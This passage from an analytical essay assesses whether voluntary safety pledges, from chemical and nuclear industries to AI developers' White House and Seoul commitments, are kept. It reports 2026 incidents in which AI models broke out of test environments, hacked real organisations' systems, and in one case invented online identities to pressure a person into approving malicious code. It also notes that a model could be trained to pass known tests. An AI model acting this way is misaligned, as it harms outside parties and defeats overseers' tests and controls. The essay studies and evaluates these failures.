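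In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna used data from 821 plants to compare emissions at members' plants before and after this change with emissions at other chemical plants over the same years. They found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), Li, Khanna and Vidovic did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed small improvements, but probably not a large one.

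The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they did not limit its emissions. In a 2013 draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues report that the law covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. By the time auditors arrived, the law already required non-members to do most of what members had promised.

Evidence is more encouraging for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that companies can hire an outside auditor to certify they meet. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an analysis of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than others, and that these then improved further. ISO 14001 also certifies management systems rather than emissions, so certifying systems can't be the only reason certification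 failed in Responsible Care. The timing of the audit may have mattered. Factories knew about the ISO audit before they applied, so it could deter careless ones, whereas Responsible Care introduced its audit 16 years after the programme began, when its members had already joined.

The American Chemistry Council still publishes the programme's results. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45%, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of plants reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, so emissions per reporting plant fell by about a tenth. Without figures for comparable non-members, readers can't tell how much of any change is due to the promise.

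### The wider record

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), firms outside the programmes performed 7.7% better than those inside. Where members monitored themselves, the gap was 24%. Darnall blamed weak goals and members who took the credit without doing the work. Part of the gap could also exist because worse performers were more likely to join, so the figures don't show that joining makes a company worse. Still, an evaluator who picked companies by their membership would often have picked the wrong ones.

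*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that results depended on how rigorous a programme's rules and procedures were. Well-governed programmes improved their members' environmental performance. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) reviewed the research and concluded that regulation typically has a strong positive influence, while voluntary pressure on its own is unlikely to achieve much.

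Voluntary programmes that appear successful can turn out to have achieved less when researchers look more closely. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It later announced that releases had halved. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) describes three studies of the programme. One credited it with reductions of about 28% in its first three years. Another found that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme began, which they could count because the agency measured progress from 1988. A third found no benefit in the chemical industry after excluding two ozone-depleting substances that an international treaty was forcing firms to give up anyway.

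Asking whether a company kept its promise isn't enough. An AI developer may promise to run a test that it already runs, or one that a new law is about to require. If it keeps such a promise, we learn very little about what it will do when a promise becomes expensive to keep.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes have small effects at best, and work best when regulation is a real threat. Even in one of the more favourable studies of ISO 14001, certified plants spent only about a week less in violation of the law than other plants. Strict programmes also had trouble recruiting members. The agency's flagship scheme for environmental leaders had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible plants, and some members broke more rules and released more toxic chemicals than their sector's average.

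### The nuclear exception

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the utilities' support for INPO to their recognition that any one of them could affect all the others. They also had a financial stake in each other's care because, as the blogger Jack Devanney notes, nuclear plants in effect insure one another under American liability law.

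INPO has about 300 staff and borrows 60 more from the industry. It inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, an Oil & Gas Journal article on the official inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The teams include experienced people from other plants, who are harder to fool than a non-expert with a checklist. INPO's Jeff Place says in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), that when inspectors find a serious gap, they document it and its causes, then work with the plant to make sure it is closed.

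Some utilities resisted INPO in its first five years. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, senior executives reviewed INPO and responded by giving it more authority. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new management or even a shutdown. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which may make plant staff more candid but stops the public from checking the reports.

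GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, noted that INPO has no legal power over utilities. But INPO can prompt action against them by organisations that do have power. King and Lenox mention that INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO.

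The industry's performance improved greatly. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of the electricity it could have and shut down automatically about seven times a year. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* puts the later figures at about 91% and, for the average reactor, no automatic shutdowns.

It is harder to say how much of this was INPO's doing than the praise for it suggests. Every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. Utilities also made more money when output improved, so they had reason to improve it without any promise. Camacho cites 1998 modelling at MIT that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work, but the result depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO. Ho Nieh, the regulator's current chair, is in a position to compare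 its inspections with INPO's, and he considers INPO's "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

The figures also mostly measure reliability. Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Roughly 100 reactors running for 46 years gives about 4,600 reactor-years, which is enough to rule out a high risk but not to show that the risk is very low. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,500 chance of an accident per year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, even though a fleet of that size would average one accident every 15 years.

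### Volkswagen's clean diesels

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars to Americans as clean. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from two Volkswagen models driven on ordinary roads. Both emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both could pass in a laboratory. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cause was software, installed in about 482,000 cars, that recognised the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, emissions were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen confessed only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

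One scandal can't show how many advertised virtues are false. But this company faced a numerical limit, a regulator and heavy penalties, and its deception still went undetected for years because it knew exactly what the test would look like. People exposed the deception by measuring the cars in normal use.

### What kept promises have in common

Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes are backed by an outside threat and have clear, impartial checks, often by third parties. The table compares the three cases.

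| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Volkswagen's diesels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Mostly by the company itself | Visiting experts, with a regulator behind them | A laboratory test that the car could recognise |
| Terms | Procedures, with no fixed targets for pollution | Detailed standards and shared performance data | A legal limit on emissions |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Pressure on boards, insurance costs, possible shutdown | Fines, recalls, loss of approval to sell |
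| Who loses if one company fails | The whole industry, in reputation | Every utility, in reputation and money | Mostly Volkswagen |

Chemical firms also had shared losses but mostly left each other alone, so shared losses alone were not enough. Neither were measurable terms and sanctions at Volkswagen, where monitoring was weak. INPO had all four, so we can't tell from its record which ones it needed. INPO also depends on the regulator more than its admirers sometimes notice. Nieh has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If part of that culture comes from the threat of inspection, the cuts could weaken it.

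### How far this carries over to AI

AI developers resemble chemical companies in some relevant ways. One company's disaster could discredit them all, competition rewards whoever spends less on care, and most of their safety frameworks, like the codes, are vague about how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator can therefore reasonably start by assuming that signing a pledge that has no checks or penalties does little to change how a company behaves.

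These studies measure average pollution and accidents, so they don't show what share of firms kept their promises, which is the base rate we need. Nobody could calculate that share for Responsible Care, because a promise of "ongoing reduction" with no amount attached is almost impossible to break.

Because there are only a few frontier developers, they can watch each other more easily than 1,500 companies can. But their small number is a drawback for researchers, who will have no non-signers for comparison if every developer signs the same pledge, as happened with INPO.

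In other respects the nuclear utilities had an easier task. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says other industries thinking of copying it should bear in mind that utilities were regional and competed little, used nearly identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Even the nuclear industry is finding this kind of cooperation hard now that it has start-ups. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for suppliers. Another said it was too early to commit. Place says INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it can talk to some of the newcomers.

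AI developers also replace their leading models within months, while Responsible Care took 16 years to go from its first codes to compulsory audits. An audit of last year's model may miss what the new one can do. A developer that knows which tests are coming can train a model to pass them.

The chemical studies were possible because the law required factories to report what they released, and because chemists knew roughly how toxic each substance was. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no agreed unit of harm, and the worst outcomes that developers warn about have never happened. The nuclear industry has partly solved this problem. Meltdowns are too rare to count, so INPO counts smaller events that could lead to them, and in 2020 it set out to halve their number within ten years. An AI developer could similarly publish how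 often its models evade a safeguard or act outside their instructions. These counts would give outsiders something to measure long before a catastrophe, provided someone other than the developer did the counting.

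## How well have AI developers kept their voluntary promises?

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from two lists of safety promises, one that AI companies agreed with the White House in 2023 and one they agreed with the British and South Korean governments in 2024. Because many companies signed each list, outsiders can judge them by the same standard.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous faults, share information about risks, and protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-generated audio and images,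 publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text of the eight commitments. The commitment on public reporting, for instance, became seven indicators, including whether the company reports its model's limitations. A company got the point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest until it agreed.

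| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of the ten others | 41% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |

The 16 companies averaged 53% (52% in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper). The top six companies, which averaged 74%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

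OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. The two scorers at first disagreed on one answer in four, so gaps of one or two indicators mean little. Apple met four, which is too far behind these three to be explained by a few borderline answers, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on guarding model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (A chart in the paper shows an average of 22.9% because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it zero. The 17% average matches the count of 11 zeros.) Some of those zeros have innocent explanations. A few signatories hardly train models, Meta openly releases the weights of some of its best models, and describing security measures in full would help thieves. Still, for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company found something it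 could safely publish.

The high scores can also be misleading. Labelling AI-made sound and images scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average would be about 47%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which companies have reason to advertise whether or not they have promised to. Only five reported the results of safety evaluations.

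### What the scores measure

These scores measure disclosure. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their promises, so a company that kept one without publishing evidence would score zero. A company could also publish the right document and still behave badly. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models by attacking them, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

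Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. Even so, companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers counted these only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a reward scheme for people who find security flaws, without saying whether it covered the company's AI, and the researchers gave it no point for the scheme.

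Evaluators of other pledges have had the same trouble getting evidence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, assessed an accord on AI in elections. In December 2024 it asked all 27 signatories for more information, and twelve replied. One of its ratings was "commitment met per self-report".

The study also can't show what companies would have done if they had signed nothing. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this would reverse the pattern in the chemical industry, where dirtier firms were more likely to be members. Signing early would then be some evidence that a company was careful, though not that the pledge was the cause.

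Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company is careful enough. Soon after the first seven companies signed, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments didn't explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could run every test, get alarming results, release the model anyway and still have kept its promises.

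### Seoul: a promise with a deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the framework, the company would state which risks it considered intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below an intolerable level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

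The deadline fell on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the group's tracker as showing that six companies fully complied, four partly complied and six fell short.

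Lists kept by METR, a model-testing organisation, identify most of the developers involved. The table combines METR's March 2025 survey with its later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company had published by March 2025 | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A finished framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft | xAI |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
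| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The share of companies that kept the promise depends on what counts as keeping it. Six of the 16 companies (38%) satisfied The Midas Project on every point, 9 (56%) had a finished framework, and 12 (75%) had at least a draft or related document. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had a finished framework.

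This is also the best evidence that a voluntary promise has changed what AI companies do. METR's August 2024 survey covered three companies' frameworks, and its March 2025 survey covered twelve, including two from companies that had joined the pledge late. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise required almost nothing new of them. Most of the others seem to have written theirs to meet the deadline.

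Progress stopped after the deadline. METR still counted the same twelve in December 2025. Two of the four late joiners, the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025) and published nothing. xAI set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version of its framework and missed it (Çelebi, 2025). The framework it eventually produced, dated 20 August, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" (xAI, 2025).

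Publishing a framework was an easier part of the promise than being willing to stop. According to METR's survey, only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, of the original 16 signatories, had frameworks that set conditions for halting both a model's release and its development.

Finding out whether companies follow their frameworks is even harder. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists both Anthropic and xAI as having "substantially implemented" theirs, because both companies said so in a survey. A month later, the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI a D. The list also includes Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the companies with a published framework, but METR found none, and the institute itself said in its 2026 ratings that there isn't one.

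### Models that came out before their safety reports

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish a report on every major new model, including the safety tests they had run. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) found in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it still hadn't appeared a week later. They also reported that OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up the results, weeks after releasing the tool.

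xAI went further in July 2025 and released Grok 4 with no report at all, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI hadn't signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, though the missing report was there for anyone to notice.

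Google would have a weak case for saying that it was late but broke no promise. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote covers what a report should contain and not when it is due, but people use a safety report to decide whether and how to use a model, and a report published weeks after they have started is too late for that. These cases don't give a failure rate, since journalists write about missing reports and seldom about punctual ones. They do show that two of the three companies with the best disclosure scores released a model without first publishing its safety report.

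### When the safeguards came due

A promise to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerous requires little of a company until it has such a model. Over about three months in the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might be able to help extremists make biological weapons, so all four had to show what they had done about it.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared their answers. Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who grades AI companies, thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters would stop dangerous answers. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its filters. xAI had announced its safeguards only in August, the month after Grok 4 came out, and the model still answered direct requests about making a nerve agent. (Stein-Perlman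 allows that xAI may have meant its filters to be narrow.)

On protecting the models from theft, Stein-Perlman found no company fully convincing. Anthropic said it could keep out organised criminals, which would be good enough if true, but its security standard didn't cover theft by many of its own insiders. OpenAI didn't say which thieves it was protected against. Google DeepMind's claim was believable but promised too little security, and xAI's was "very implausible". These are one critic's judgements of what the companies had published. They matter because they put the promises to a real test, and the four companies' answers differed in quality far more than their mission statements do.

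### What the ratings agree on

The broadest regular rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For its summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert graded against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the results on a scale where an A is 4.0. The table compares the new grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

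| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
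| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.52 for xAI. The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and at least some of its reviewers share its worries. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Such a panel may grade every company harshly, and may be hardest on one like Mistral, whose leaders play down the danger.

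Other raters using different methods ranked the companies in a similar order. The Midas Project ranked Anthropic first, as did Stelling and colleagues, who graded the safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues ranked it second to OpenAI. This agreement is less independent than it sounds, because all four raters relied heavily on documents the companies had published, and a company that is good at writing such documents will do well with all of them.

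A company at the top of the rankings therefore has fair support for claiming to be more careful than one at the bottom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish, test and plan more than xAI or Mistral does, and nobody has ranked them otherwise. There is much less evidence that any one of those three is more careful than the other two.

The ratings don't support the sufficiency claim. Under "existential safety", the experts judged whether companies are ready to control far more capable systems, and the best grade was a D+. The panel called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". The grades may be low because nobody yet knows how to control such systems, but that wouldn't make the risk any smaller.

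### The break-ins of 2026

Documents are only indirect evidence of outcomes, but in the summer of 2026 several companies reported similar incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In August, Meta became the third company to report such a case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's models had done the same.

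The causes were mundane. In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, somebody had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation. It still judged that they had behaved badly, because they discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards in its released products, as is usual in such tests.

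These reports contain no evidence that companies with a reputation for care had better outcomes. The four companies involved have the four highest grades in the July index. But incident counts alone are not a reliable measure of safety, since they would rank Mistral and xAI, which have none in these reports, as the safest developers.

That would be a mistake, because the public hears only about incidents that a company has found and chosen to disclose. Here is an invented example.

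| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 5 | 20 |
| Share the company finds | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those it discloses | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents the public hears about | 4 | 1 |

Company B has had four times as many incidents as Company A but looks four times as safe. A company that never tests its models for hacking ability will look even safer, because it can't have accidents during those tests.

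The number of incidents a company finds depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search 141,000 test records in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the agent missed a case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident in September, after widening the search to 481 million records and finding no others. Four cases in 141,000 records is about one in 35,000. This rate would be more informative if other developers published theirs, calculated the same way. Anthropic has urged other companies to search their own records, and it has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

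The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the institute found in August that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken "autonomous, unsanctioned action" on the internet during its tests. One agent had invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. These weren't normal conditions, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same point about its own model. Even so, the same outside body observed unsanctioned action by both companies' models.

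The incidents are therefore almost worthless as evidence for or against a developer's claim to be more careful than others. They are better evidence about whether its care is enough. Precautions that people were relying on failed at several of the best-graded developers, and in Anthropic's case it took a special search to discover this. The harm was limited, and tests exist partly to reveal such problems. But a company that says its care is enough still has to explain why the next failure will also be small.

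### Kept, broken, rewritten or never tested

A list of kept and broken promises is incomplete, because a company can change a promise before it comes due, or the situation it was meant for may never arise.

| What happened | Example | What it tells an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Nine of the 16 Seoul signatories published a finished framework | A little, since it cost little |
| Broken | xAI missed the Seoul deadline for a finished framework, and then its own | A good deal, since keeping it would have been cheap |
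| Rewritten before it came due | Four leading developers weakened their promises to pause | Much about durability, if the change made the promise easier to keep |
| Never tested | A company well behind the frontier promised not to release an intolerably dangerous model | Almost nothing so far |

Some cases are hard to classify. For example, whether Google's late report on Gemini counts as a kept or broken promise depends on how strict the standard is.

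Rewriting promises distorts the record most, because a company that changes a promise in time never has to break it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, which the reviewers called moving the goalposts. Axios read the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything lasting. Stein-Perlman gives a smaller example from 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some insiders just before it had to comply.

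A company can revise its safety framework without weakening its promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between 2023 and 2026, and it would also be careless for a company never to update such a document while its models changed this fast. To judge a revision, an evaluator can compare the old and new wording and ask whether the old wording would have required the company to do something expensive.

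Many frameworks also contain an escape clause, which is wording that lets a developer relax a commitment. In the 2025 versions that Stein-Perlman quotes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all left themselves room to do less if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm what the competitor had done, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than that competitor. Google DeepMind wrote only that its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on" whether others adopted them too. xAI had no such clause, but that doesn't make it the most reliable of the four, because a company that commits to very little doesn't need one.

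AI developers seem to keep promises to publish something much more often than promises to stop something. Nine of 16 companies published a finished framework, including all of the biggest developers. A strict coder who counts weakening a promise as failure would score the four leading developers 0 out of 4 on the promise to pause. By the rule of succession, that gives the next such promise about a 17% chance of surviving as written. Four cases may not support even that estimate. The companies were watching one another, so their decisions weren't independent, and reviewers are more likely to notice a promise that a company dropped than one it quietly kept to its own disadvantage. A lenient coder would say that none of the four promises had come due and count them all as untested.

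It is hard to tell whether companies have kept the central Seoul promise, which was not to develop or release a model whose risks are intolerable. Each company decides which risks are intolerable, runs or commissions most of the tests, and judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a company released a model it should have held back, its records might show only that the model had passed.

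## What happened to developers founded as the careful alternative?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the four leading developers that have weakened a promise to pause, were founded at least partly in response to the dangers of AI. They and the younger Safe Superintelligence most closely resemble a developer that calls itself the careful exception today. Their founders expected pressure to cut corners and set up safeguards against it, so these histories are mainly evidence about the durability claim.

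### DeepMind's ethics board

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was warning about advanced AI before the company opened in London in 2010. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders required Google to agree to create an ethics board to oversee the technology and not to use DeepMind's work for military purposes.

Google never named the board's members or published any of their decisions. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had turned them down. In February 2025 Google withdrew its company-wide 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security.

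Hassabis may have had good reasons for the change. But founders have the most bargaining power just before they sell, and DeepMind's founders used theirs to get an agreement whose terms stayed private. Outsiders still can't tell how much of it Google honored.

### OpenAI, from counterweight to competitor

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly keep developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". (The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so OpenAI was partly a reaction to DeepMind.

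OpenAI's founders first relied on having no investors. When they gave that up in 2019, they left the non-profit's board in charge of the new capped-profit company and limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, the board's control of the company failed the first time it seriously mattered, because they had the legal right to dismiss him but no way to make the staff stay.

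In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. In its most measurable safety promise, it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. By May 2024, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

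The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total by July 2024 and just over 1% by July 2027. A strict rater would say OpenAI broke the promise when it disbanded the team. A lenient one would wait until the four years are up, but would then have to take OpenAI's word for it, because the company never published its total computing power or the team's share.

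OpenAI has also reversed what it says about rivals. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In April 2025, it added an escape clause to its safety framework that allows it to take less care if a rival is careless.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the caps on investors' returns. It no longer has the freedom from investors that its founders put first in 2015. A defender can still say that the non-profit remains in control, because it kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt a release.

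Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, has no comparable record yet. It raised about $3 billion in its first year and a half without selling anything, so its promise to put safety ahead of commercial pressure was easy to keep in that time. In late 2025, Sutskever said in an interview that the company might not go straight to superintelligence, partly because he thought people should see powerful AI before it arrives in full. That may be wise, but selling products would give the company customers and rivals to worry about. It should count as an untested case until it has had to choose between those pressures and its safety work.

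### Anthropic's promise to pause

Dario Amodei left a senior research job at OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In September 2023 the company published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic required sets of safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for increasingly dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3, for example, was meant to stop people of modest means from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

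The promise to pause gave the policy its force. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the 2023 text, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but the current version omits this promise.

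In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself a narrow exception for "a situation of extreme emergency". This would apply if, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. The company would consult governments before using the exception.

Anthropic greatly widened the exception in version 2.0, released in October 2024. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

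| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | An emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A rival creates a serious risk by passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
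| 3.4, July 2026 | Whenever none of its promises about competitors applies | Publish its reasoning, and get approval from the board and trustees if it relies on rivals' risks |

The 2024 exception was easier to meet than the 2023 one, which might never have applied. It required only a careless competitor, and Anthropic had always expected to have one.

Anthropic made smaller changes too. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported several shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that none of them had made its models much more dangerous. Few outsiders would have noticed a three-day delay, and reporting it is a sign that the company takes its rules seriously. But Anthropic responded by relaxing the rule it had missed, doubling the interval between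 full rounds of testing to six months because three months had led to rushed work.

In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Less than two months later, it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, so the old promise would have required tests for the next level around then. In the same few weeks, it narrowed its security standard, the change Stein-Perlman criticised. Both changes had a technical reason and spared Anthropic some work that was nearly due.

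### The split in version 3.0

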